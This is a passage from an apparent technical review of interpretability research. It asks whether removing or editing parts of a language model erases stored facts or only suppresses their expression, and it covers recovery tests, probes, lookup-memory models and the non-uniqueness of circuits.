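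A model that recovers a suppressed fact through reasoning may have inferred it from other facts, so the suppressed fact could still be gone from its original place. For example, a model that has lost the direct link from France to Paris could write down that the French president lives in the Élysée Palace and that the palace is in Paris, then infer the capital. Meaningless filler text could serve as a control. If the suppressed answer returns after filler, the model did not need to write down any related facts first.

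Failure after reasoning is also weak evidence that a fact is no longer stored, because a damaged model may produce wrong intermediate facts that lead it to a wrong answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests of intact models, reasoning with only correct intermediate facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this gap arises because hard questions cause errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

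Repeated answers have a simpler problem, which is luck. If each answer has a probability *p* of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that guesses at random from 1,000 cities has about a 10% chance of naming Paris at least once in 100 attempts. With four options, it has a 94% chance of picking the correct one at least once in ten attempts. Repeated sampling therefore can't show whether a fact is still stored if the questions are multiple-choice. For open questions, the results need to be compared with those for facts the model never knew.

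The formula can also be applied to Bayazit and colleagues' perplexity results on WordNet facts. At the average probabilities they measured, 100 attempts would produce the right word at least once about 45% of the time before the removal and 18% afterwards. The removal clearly reduced the chance of a right answer but did not eliminate it, although a model could also produce a common word like "map" without knowing anything about charts.

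### Reading hidden states with a probe

An experimenter can also bypass the model's answer and look for the fact in its hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to do this. For an athlete's sport, it might take the hidden state *h* at the end of the prompt and compute

$$P(\text{sport} \mid h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where the experimenter learns *W* and *b* from examples with known answers. If the probe can identify the sport after the removal, the fact seems to have reached that layer.

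But the probe may have learned the fact from its training labels. Suppose an experimenter trains it on hidden states from prompts about France, labelled "Paris". The hidden states will still show that the prompts are about France, because the model needs this information to process the text. The probe can then learn that France goes with Paris even if the model has lost the connection. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so with a few dozen training examples a probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones.

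The remedy is to train the probe on facts that the removal left alone and test it on the suppressed ones. The probe then has to find a general signal for "basketball" that also applies to athletes outside its training data. This works only when several subjects share an answer. Many athletes play basketball, but only one country has Paris as its capital, so a probe trained only on other countries' capitals could not output "Paris". For such facts, the experimenter can decode hidden states with the model's own output layer, as in the experiment where the decoded word changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". This needs no training, but it can miss information in a form that the output layer does not decode.

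Even a well-trained probe may rely on clues instead of a stored fact. If a name suggests a nationality whose athletes mostly play one sport, the probe can predict the sport better than chance even when the model doesn't store it. Testing the probe on athletes whose sport the intact model never stored would show how much such clues contribute.

A probe can also miss a fact that the model stores, because it reads activations and a particular prompt may not bring the fact from the weights into the activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes perform poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though the right prompts can still elicit the information from those models. In the toy model, this would correspond to a gate before the store that stops the question from reaching it.

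The masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained left the lower half of the layers unchanged, so the hidden states there are identical before and after masking. Any probe that can read a target fact from those hidden states in the intact model can therefore also read it in the masked one.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up or where it answers

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, changed the same facts in two different parts of a model, then used retraining and probing to compare how far each change altered the stored facts and not just their expression. They tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on facts linking athletes to basketball, baseball or football.

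One part was the group of MLP layers that seem to look up an athlete's sport. The researchers found them by training probes at every layer and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. The other part consisted of components picked by output tracing, their term for methods that rank components by their effect on the final answer alone. Both parts had the same number of weights. The researchers fine-tuned only the chosen weights until the model gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, using the loss

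$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first term rewards the new, false sport, the second keeps other athletes' sports correct, and the third preserves performance on ordinary text.

They then retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half, following Deeb and Roger.

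| Test after the edit | Edited at the lookup layers | Edited at output-traced components |
|---|---|---|
| Original sports recovered by retraining on other athletes | about 20% | up to 63% |
| Original sport readable by a probe in early layers | least of all the edits | almost 100% at its peak |
| New sport carries over to multiple choice | yes, with accuracy more than 40% above the other edits | hardly |

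These averages over the three models suggest that edits at output-traced components mostly changed how the models expressed the sport and left the original information in place, while edits at the lookup layers changed the information itself.

The probe result partly follows from the design. Editing late components cannot change hidden states in earlier layers, so a probe there will still detect the original sport. The researchers also used probes to choose the lookup layers, which makes it less surprising that editing those layers changed what probes could detect. The retraining and multiple-choice tests are more independent evidence, but the retraining test used only 8 or 32 held-out athletes per model. If its figures are plain accuracies, guessing among three sports would give 33%, so a score of 20% would mean that the model was still giving many of the new, false answers. That would show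 that the edit was durable, but not that it had removed every trace of the old fact.

The same comparison showed little difference on CounterFact, a dataset of more varied facts, because retraining on half of the edited facts recovered almost none of the others, wherever the model had been edited. On multiple-choice questions, however, models edited outside the lookup layers still gave the original answers more often than models edited within them. Some of the original facts were probably still stored, even though retraining on unrelated facts did not recover them.

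Guo and colleagues also trained masks that set individual weights to zero, a method they based on the work of Bayazit and colleagues. When a mask could remove weights from anywhere in the model, or only from output-traced components, it removed a larger share of the weights that extract an answer than of those that look up the fact. This makes it more likely that the masks in GPT-2 small also acted mainly on expression, but the evidence is indirect because the models and facts were different.

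### Combining the results

The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern, assuming the controls described above are in place. "Wrong" and "right" refer to the suppressed fact unless otherwise noted.

| Fact in the prompt | Retraining on other facts, original format | Other formats, reasoning or repeated answers | Probe trained on other facts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
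| Right | Right again | Right or wrong | Often reads the fact | Stored but blocked |
| Right | Still wrong | Right more often than for facts the model never knew | May read the fact | Removed here but held elsewhere |
| Right | Still wrong | No better than for facts the model never knew | At chance | Removed |
| Wrong, also for control facts | Control facts improve too | Wrong, also for control facts | May read the fact | General damage |

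A blocked fact can be hard to distinguish from one stored elsewhere, because retraining can connect a second copy to the original question format. To check for this, the experimenter can look for the components that produce the recovered answer and remove them too. General damage to the model can also hide a real loss of the fact, so a model that fails even when the prompt contains the fact needs repair before the other tests are very informative.

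"Removed" is the least secure of the four readings because it is only as strong as the failed attempts to recover the fact. Deeb and Roger give the example of a model trained with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful information hard to restore by fine-tuning. The model's resistance depended on the retraining settings. After a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, retraining on other facts raised its accuracy to the level the original model reached with the same kind of training.

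## Models in which the location of a fact is known

Pretraining adjusts all of a language model's weights on texts of every kind, so even the people who trained it do not know which weights store a given fact, such as the capital of France. Researchers usually judge a selected subnetwork by what happens when they remove it, but this does not show whether the subnetwork stores the fact or only controls access to it. The alternative is to decide in advance where a fact will be stored. Deeb and Roger did this coarsely when they taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. Other researchers have used much smaller sets of weights, or have built models with a designated place for memorised information.

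### Hiding a sentence and looking for it

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, wrote new text into a known set of weights and checked whether localization methods could find it. They used 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of the model, picked 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. Each localization method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and its score was

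$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\text{injected neurons} \cap \text{selected neurons}|}{|\text{injected neurons}|}$$

GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 MLP neurons, so an injection into 0.1% of them uses about 307. A method that selects 0.5% of the neurons at random would find one or two of these.

The researchers compared five methods. One ranks neurons by their activations, another uses integrated gradients, and a third, Zero-Out, zeroes each neuron in turn. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from work on shrinking networks and learn a mask over many neurons at once. Hard Concrete searches for the smallest set of neurons sufficient to keep the sentence probable, whereas Bayazit and colleagues trained their main masks to suppress facts.

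All five methods did far better than chance. When 0.1% of neurons were injected and 0.5% were selected, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the injected neurons in three of the four models. This is good evidence that a learned mask can find a small store when one exists. However, most of the neurons it selected were wrong, because it selected five times as many as were injected.

A second benchmark used text that the models had memorised in pretraining, such as famous quotations and postal addresses. No one knows which neurons store these texts, so Chang and colleagues zeroed the selected neurons and measured what share of the text's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points, after they zeroed 0.5% of the neurons. They did not report results for Zero-Out on the larger model.

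| Method | GPT-2 XL: target text | GPT-2 XL: other memorised texts | Pythia-6.9B: target text | Pythia-6.9B: other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 | −4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

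Broadly the same methods are best at finding and erasing the target on both benchmarks. Hard Concrete does slightly better than Slimming overall, followed by Zero-Out and integrated gradients, with activations last. The benchmarks cannot be compared on specificity, because the injection benchmark has no other texts to protect.

On the deletion benchmark, integrated gradients did the least damage to other memorised texts, but it also erased less of the target, so it is fairer to compare removals that erase about the same amount. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete lowered the score by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other texts, which is no worse than the result for integrated gradients at 0.5%. Hard Concrete also did no worse in GPT-2 XL, but integrated gradients remained more specific in Pythia-2.8B.

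Even with the best methods, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged recall of other addresses, and removing those for a quotation from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible affected other such quotations. The methods may be imprecise, or the models may use the same neurons for related texts. The deletion benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody knows where the models store the texts.

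The injection benchmark may penalize methods unfairly, because they lose points for missing any of the chosen neurons, even those that may have little effect after training. Chang and colleagues partly addressed this by injecting into fewer neurons, and recall rose. They also studied sentences recited word for word, which they distinguish from facts that a model can state in many ways.

The benchmark would be a good test of the masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained. If a mask suppressed an injected fact but selected few of the injected weights, the weights it selected would belong to a gate or some other part of the route.

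### Facts that a model can recite but not use

An experimenter who writes all the training text knows exactly which facts a model has seen and in what form. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They chose these at random, except that the place of work followed from the employer. In the basic version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. The entry for Anya Briar Forger began with her birth date and named her employer, Meta Platforms, in the fifth sentence.

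The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Yet they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people. Accuracy was 33% for birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and these figures imply an average of about 5% for the other five attributes. Training a model with 682 million weights on each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem.

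More varied training text did.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Probes show why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had learned to associate the company with the particular sentences before it rather than with Anya. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, a probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

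Under the definition used here, the first model stores Anya's employer, because it can produce the employer from the opening of her biography, which doesn't mention it. But it can't do so from her name alone, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. This is the clearest known case of a model storing facts that it mostly can't use to answer questions. A mask could suppress the employer in the biography and pass every test based on sentence completion, but it would hardly affect the model's answers to questions, which were mostly wrong already.

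The fine-tuning was in effect a recovery test on a model from which nobody had removed anything. It failed to recover the facts even though the model stored them, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that such tests can miss stored facts. Each fact depended on its own preceding text, so fine-tuning could not repair access to all of them through one shared mechanism.

When the training data mixed the biographies with questions about half the people from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography each. The model first learned answers from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. Variety therefore seems to teach the model to attach facts to names in general, in addition to repeating particular facts in new words.

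Most well-known facts appear online in many wordings, so the failure is probably rare for facts like the capital of France and more common for facts that few texts mention. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) cites earlier work as showing that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large ones do. The experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to how wording affects storage, but it does not locate the weights that hold a fact.

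### Training a model to keep knowledge in one place

The next group of methods controls the location during training. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let each piece of text change only certain parts of a model. For a set of activations *a* and a mask *m*, they replace *a* with

$$a' = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot [a]_{\text{detach}}$$

Because *a*′ equals *a*, the model's predictions do not change. But where *m* is 0, no gradient passes back, so that part of the model learns nothing from the text.

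Cloud and colleagues used this method to train a model with 28 million weights on children's stories so that one topic could later be removed. They added extra neurons and reduced or even reversed learning in the original neurons of the chosen layers for selected tokens in stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. They wanted a model that predicts forest stories badly and cannot easily relearn them. They report that when only some of the forest stories were labelled, this worked better than training a new model without the labelled stories.

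It can do so because the designated part also picks up related material that was not assigned to it, an effect called absorption. In a model with 303 million weights, learning about the token "California" was routed to a single entry of the residual stream. Afterwards that entry was also aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Absorption helps when removing a whole topic but is a drawback when removing one fact, because neighbouring facts may also be removed.

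Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried a similar scheme in which texts that recur in the training data change only one group of neurons, and all other texts change only the rest. The model predicted new text worse than an ordinarily trained one, even with every neuron in place. Removing the neurons reserved for memorisation made it worse still, and this damage grew as training went on. The general neurons had always worked alongside the reserved ones and had come to depend on them. Damage to other abilities after an ablation therefore does not prove that the removed part had learned them.

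Their own method switches parts of the model on and off instead of blocking gradients. An identifier for each text activates a small set of neurons, the "sinks", which stay off while the model trains on other texts. The remaining neurons train on every text. What they memorise about one text tends to fade as they train on others, but the sinks are off during that training, so the memorised content gradually accumulates in them. Because the remaining neurons regularly operate without any given sink, removing it should also disrupt them less.

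Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, repeating some children's stories within a large body of web text. Under ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of that gap, and the model still predicted new text as well as an ordinarily trained one. This suggests that much of the memorised material was in the sinks, as intended, but some had probably leaked into the shared neurons. The researchers measured word-by-word prediction, so it is unclear whether the model could still answer a question about one of the stories.

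### Models with a lookup memory

Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the model a large, separate lookup table of learned vectors (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). At each position, a fixed rule converts the last few tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", into addresses in the table. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the residual stream and controls how much of them gets through. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gate suppresses them when they conflict with the context. The addresses depend only on the tokens, so an experimenter can list the entries the model will look up for a question before running it.

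Cheng and colleagues switched off the whole memory in a trained model with 27 billion weights, without retraining the rest. The model kept 29–44% of its original performance on factual benchmarks, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the answer, so the damage was not a general failure to answer questions. However, they warn that part of the damage may have occurred because the model had never trained without its memory.

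They conclude that the memory is the model's primary repository of knowledge. The memory clearly matters for factual questions, but the result does not show that it contains the answers. They also find that with the memory, early layers do not have to recognise names. An entry for "Princess of Wales" might therefore only identify Diana as the subject of the question, while later layers supply her date of birth. Without the entry, the model would fail to retrieve a fact that it still stores elsewhere.

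This design is no longer confined to research models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion weights in two such memories.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, came closer to testing individual facts. They wrote new facts into the memory of LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that also looks up vectors for short runs of tokens, and left every other weight alone. Their method has three steps:

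1. The model produces several wordings of the query, such as who employs a person named Alex, and the researchers find a change to the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer to all of them.
2. They list the table entries that each wording uses at the end of Alex's name.
3. They calculate one update for each entry by minimising

$$\|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

The matrix *A* records which entries each wording uses, *B* holds the desired changes, and *U* holds the updates *u*. The penalty λ is larger for entries that belong to short or common runs of tokens, because many unrelated texts use those entries.

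After 2,000 edits from the CounterFact dataset, the method succeeded on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of unseen paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated queries fell from 86.8% to 85.2%.

Cai and colleagues then switched off some of the updates while the model answered. Switching off the updates for the fact in question sharply reduced success on both the original prompts and the paraphrases, nearly as much as switching off every update did. On average, the model went back to preferring the old answer. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen updates from other edits, matched for the length of the token run, made no difference. This amounts to a matched-fact control.

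In this experiment, a few edited entries at a known location determine how the model answers, and they are both necessary and specific. But the original vectors stayed in place, so the experiment doesn't show where the model stored the old facts.

Even in this model, whether an edit works depends on how the question is worded. Fine-tuning only the entries that the original prompt uses at the end of the subject's name succeeded on 99.0% of the edited prompts but only 59.1% of the paraphrases, because a paraphrase can use different entries. With EngramEdit, about 2% of paraphrases used none of the entries updated for their fact, and these paraphrases accounted for half of all paraphrase failures. About three-quarters of them must therefore have failed, compared with 1–2% of the other paraphrases.

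EngramEdit is similarly limited on questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. On MQuAKE, it was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method when the model wrote out its reasoning, but only about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered directly. This is probably because the model looks up entries in the table using written tokens. If it works out "Simba" internally, it doesn't look up an entry for "Simba", but it can once it has written the name.

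### How far this carries over to ordinary models

The edited memory shows that a transformer can answer questions from a small, removable store, but it is not evidence that ordinary pretraining produces one, because the designers built the table and the editors chose which entries to change.

The most direct evidence on ordinary training comes from another experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, and it supports the opposite conclusion. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 texts repeated 128 times each. In one version the repeated texts were normal stories, and in the other they were stories with strings of random tokens attached. Removing neurons selected with integrated gradients erased the memorised texts with random strings well, but the normal stories much less well. With a pruning method, removing the normal stories also harmed the model's general ability more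 than removing the texts with random strings.

They explain this by saying that a model memorises natural text with the same machinery it uses for language in general. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent does not settle on a solution that keeps the two separate. The proof depends on assumptions that a real transformer may not meet, and a memorised story is much longer than a fact. But the experiment is still a reason to be cautious about interpreting high recall on injected sentences. Those sentences are normal English, but Chang and colleagues forced each one into a few neurons while the rest of the model stayed frozen, which never happens in pretraining. When they erased text that GPT-2 XL had memorised naturally, removing neurons across many layers worked much better than removing the same number from almost any single layer. The exception was the first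 layer, but removing neurons there also badly damaged the other memorised texts.

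## Whether the subnetwork is unique, and what a removal can prove

If a model kept a group of facts in one small set of weights, repeated searches for that set should find mostly the same weights. Bayazit and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by training masks with three random seeds for the same WordNet facts, which were those around "communication", "location" and "representation". Of the weights that at least one of the three masks selected, only about 3.7% were in all three.

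They also removed different combinations of the three masks. The last three columns show the change in perplexity.

| Masks over | Removed | Share removed | Target facts | Control facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | one mask | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| | everything in any mask | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| | only what at least two masks share | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
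| | only what all three masks share | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |
| Neurons | one mask | 4.8% | +396.0 | +22.3 | +4.1 |
| | everything in any mask | 7.2% | +2,743.0 | +86.9 | +6.6 |
| | only what at least two masks share | 4.5% | +290.5 | +16.1 | +3.7 |
| | only what all three masks share | 2.7% | +63.9 | +3.5 | +2.4 |

Removing only the weights that all three masks share, about 40,000, hardly suppresses the facts. Most of the suppression depends on weights that differ from one search to the next. It is therefore safer to speak of *a* subnetwork for these facts than of *the* subnetwork.

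The figures for combined weight masks may be unreliable, because the paper prints the same numbers in a second table, for combinations of masks that target different facts under one seed. The rows for single masks should match, since both tables average the same nine masks, but the other rows should differ, so one table probably contains a copying error. Bayazit and colleagues write that combining seeds multiplies the suppression by about six, and the table at least shows a change in the same direction.

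### How much overlap to expect

An overlap of 3.7% is low, but it is far above chance. If three masks each select a share *p* of the weights at random, the expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{p^3}{1-(1-p)^3}$$

which is about 0.005% for *p* = 1.2%. The masks also favour certain layers and attention heads, which raises the chance level. Even if all three drew at random from the same tenth of the weights, however, they would share only about 0.5%.

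The masks do overlap, but the weights they share may have little to do with the facts. Bayazit and colleagues also compared masks for the three different sets of facts under the same seed, and these overlapped by about 3.6%. In both comparisons, the overlap was highest in the attention output matrix of the last layer, at roughly 10–12%. All the prompts have the same "is a" form, so the shared weights may help with that kind of sentence in general.

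This comparison is not quite fair because masks trained with the same seed may share the random numbers used in the search, which could raise their overlap. Comparing masks that differ in both facts and seed would resolve this. If those overlapped much less than 3.7%, part of the overlap between seeds would be specific to the facts.

Bayazit and colleagues' neuron masks are more repeatable. Across three seeds, the masks shared 34–44% of the neurons they selected between them, and removing the neurons common to all three still suppressed the target facts moderately, with little harm to the control facts. If the neuron masks of Elhelo and colleagues were as repeatable within one question format, their overlap of only 0.05 between formats would reflect a real difference between the formats. But Bayazit and colleagues' masks are dense, cover a group of facts, and come from a much smaller model,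 so they are only weak evidence that Elhelo and colleagues' masks are repeatable.

### Why different masks can suppress the same facts

One possible explanation is that the model stores each fact several times, in what Chen, Cao and Chen call "degenerate" knowledge neurons. But each mask works on its own here, and complete copies would make each one less effective. In the toy model with two stores, "Paris" remains the top answer until both are removed.

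Masks that overlap little could instead cut the same path at different points. In the toy model, the store and the gate are separate components, and removing either has the same effect. But removing both has no more effect than removing one, whereas combining the masks greatly increased the suppression.

The results fit better with subnetworks that each make a partial contribution, with those contributions adding up. With a single mask, the log-probability of the correct word fell by an average of about 1.0 for these three sets of facts. A rough conversion from perplexity gives a drop of about 2.5 for the combined masks, close to three times as much. Perplexity makes the difference look larger because it grows exponentially as the log-probability falls.

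Additive effects also produce many alternative subsets, even without any copies. For each capital question that Yavuz studied, between 15 and 306 minimal subsets of the 12 selected neurons each produced at least half of the group's effect. For eight of the ten questions, some of these subsets had no neuron in common. Yet those neurons showed no sign of carrying information about the country in the question.

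Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, also limits what a removal can prove. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two early findings. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that are mostly inactive in normal use but take over when an experimenter ablates the heads that usually perform the task. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that other components can compensate for the loss of an important head or layer, which they called the hydra effect.

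Compensation can make a component look less important than it is. A learned mask has to suppress the answer even while the model compensates, so training may also select backup components. Some of the removed weights could then contribute nothing to the answer in the intact model.

It is also possible that the search builds a suppression instead of finding a unit that already exists. For small changes, removing a set of weights alters the log-probability *z* of the correct word by approximately

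$$\Delta z \approx -\sum_i m_i\,\theta_i\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where *m* is 1 for a removed weight and θ is the weight's value. A mask that removes 1.2% of the 42.5 million maskable weights removes about 510,000. If each removal lowered the log-probability by just two millionths, together they would lower it by 1.0, which is the average effect of a real mask. None of those weights would need any special connection to the fact.

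The search also has an enormous number of possible masks, since the number of ways to pick 510,000 weights from 42.5 million has about 1.2 million digits. Training can select weights whose removal lowers the probability of the target answers but whose effects on the control facts cancel out. Some cancellation probably occurred, because putting a few removed weights back made the control facts worse at first. But the suppression partly carried over to other wordings and to CommonsenseQA under head tuning. A combination fitted only to the original prompts would not explain that well.

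### A control for the search

Random masks show the effect of removing the same number of weights without searching for them, but not what the same search could achieve on prompts that have no fact or concept in common.

To find out, an experimenter could train masks for arbitrary sets of prompts. Each set might contain 15 unrelated sentence openings from Wikipedia, chosen so that the model predicts the next word as confidently as it predicts the target facts. Other openings would be the prompts to protect. The experimenter would keep the loss, training time and rules for choosing checkpoints the same, then compare how far each kind of mask suppresses its targets at equal sparsity and with equal harm to protected prompts.

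If arbitrary sets of facts were as easy to suppress as a WordNet set, success on the original prompts would reflect the flexibility of the search more than how the model organises knowledge. Evidence for a connection with knowledge would then have to come from other wordings and question formats. If suppressing arbitrary sets meant removing far more weights or did far more harm, that would suggest that the facts in a WordNet set share machinery.

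A second version could shuffle the facts so that each target set mixed facts about communication, location and representation. This would test whether the model groups facts by concept, but it would not show whether subnetworks for individual facts exist, because a mask could suppress a mixed set by removing a separate small store for each fact.

The experimenter could also look directly for alternative subnetworks by training a second mask for the same facts, with a penalty for selecting any weight in the first mask. Chen and colleagues used this kind of penalty to search for alternative circuits.

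### Circuits that share few connections

Chen and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a set of connections (edges) between components, such as one from an attention head to a later MLP. They looked for circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, does not test a stored fact, because the answer is in the prompt. An answer counts as correct if the right name has a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

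The researchers learned a mask over about 32,500 edges, using the same sampling method as Bayazit and colleagues, and set every edge outside the circuit to zero. They call a circuit that can perform the task under these conditions a sheaf. After finding one circuit *R*, they searched again with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here *E* is the set of all edges, *l* is an edge's score, and σ is the sigmoid function. The term penalizes reusing edges from the earlier circuit.

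Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each scored 100% alone. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%. On the other tasks they tested, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%.

The two circuits are not independent copies, however. Removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. Removing the second circuit left 1,062 of the first circuit's 1,158 edges in place, but the model still failed. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the first circuit.

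Further searches suggest that the circuits share a small core. Across 20 circuits averaging about 930 edges, 11 edges appeared in every one. Twenty random sets of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, though Chen and colleagues emphasise how few the shared edges are. Those 11 edges alone scored over 90%, and three of them scored 86.7%.

The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is well below guessing, so the damaged model tends to favour the wrong name. The edges must also affect the answer in ways other than through this chain, because if they mattered only as a chain, the first cut would break it and a second would change nothing.

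When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they ran a new search that could not use those edges, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when they searched separately for each order of the two names, they found sparse circuits that worked without the three edges. They conclude that no component is indispensable. Their results support this for single edges, but the three edges together are nearly indispensable to a circuit that must handle both orders.

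*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found that circuits depend on how an experimenter defines the task. A circuit found on one variant of a task worked on another variant, such as one with different syntax, in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Some circuits may therefore differ because a model handles different inputs differently, not because it has several mechanisms for the same input.

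How much circuits overlap also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Using another search method on the name task, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Stricter training targets might also make masks for facts more repeatable.

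Chen and colleagues argue that self-repair cannot explain their results, because the alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally. Their tests do not quite establish this, because they show that a circuit can work alone by zeroing about 96% of the model's edges, a far larger ablation than the ones that revealed backup heads. A circuit could pass this test even if the intact model made little use of it.

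### Why several explanations can fit

Small models, like large ones, can have more than one explanation. According to Yavuz's summary, Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated every candidate explanation for networks trained on toy tasks, which are small enough to make this possible. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. The explanations were generally not identifiable, meaning that the evidence did not single out one from all the others.

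For transformers, Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion with a counting argument. They assume that each edge makes a small, fixed contribution to the logits on each prompt, and that these contributions add up. There are far more possible circuits than there are noticeably different sets of logits, so some circuits must produce nearly the same output. For circuits with *s* of the model's *E* edges, two different circuits must match to within δ if

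$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

The left side counts the possible circuits. On the right, *B* is the largest contribution any edge can make to a logit, and *D* is the number of logits recorded across all prompts. If two circuits' logits differ from the full model's by less than half the gap between the full model's top two answers, both circuits will give its top answer.

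For the first circuit in their experiment, *E* is about 32,500 and *s* is 1,158. If *B* is 1 and δ is 0.5, both invented values, the inequality holds for up to about 590 recorded logits. With more logits, matching circuits may still exist, but the argument no longer guarantees them.

The counting argument shows only that two matching circuits differ somewhere, and they could share nearly all their edges. The main theorem assumes that a pair with little overlap exists, and that pruning to a circuit changes the full model's logits only slightly. The argument explains why a unique circuit would be surprising, but the evidence that very different circuits exist comes from the experimental searches.

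### What removal measures and what it leaves out

Even a unique subnetwork would leave open what its removal proves. Let *Y*(*x*) be the logit of "Paris" for the prompt *x*, "What is the capital of France?", and let *x*′ be the same prompt with a placeholder instead of "France". *S*(*x*) stands for the subnetwork's activations on *x*, and an arrow means that the experimenter sets those activations to a chosen value. Three quantities then matter:

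$$T = Y(x) - Y(x')$$

$$R_S = Y(x) - Y(x;\ S \leftarrow 0)$$

$$M_S = Y(x';\ S \leftarrow S(x)) - Y(x')$$

*T* is the total effect of naming France. *R*, the removal effect, is how much the logit falls when the experimenter sets the subnetwork to zero. *M*, the mediated effect, is the part of *T* that can reach the answer through the subnetwork alone. *M*/*T* is the share of the total effect that passes through the subnetwork.

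In the toy model with two stores that each add 4, one store's removal effect and mediated effect are both 4. But when the effects are measured in probabilities, removing the store barely lowers the chance of "Paris", while copying its output into the placeholder run raises it by about 0.70.

Measuring in logits removes this discrepancy only when the contributions add up. The table shows four variations on the toy model, all measured in logits. In the design with a backup, the second store contributes nothing unless the first fails, and then it supplies the full 4 logits.

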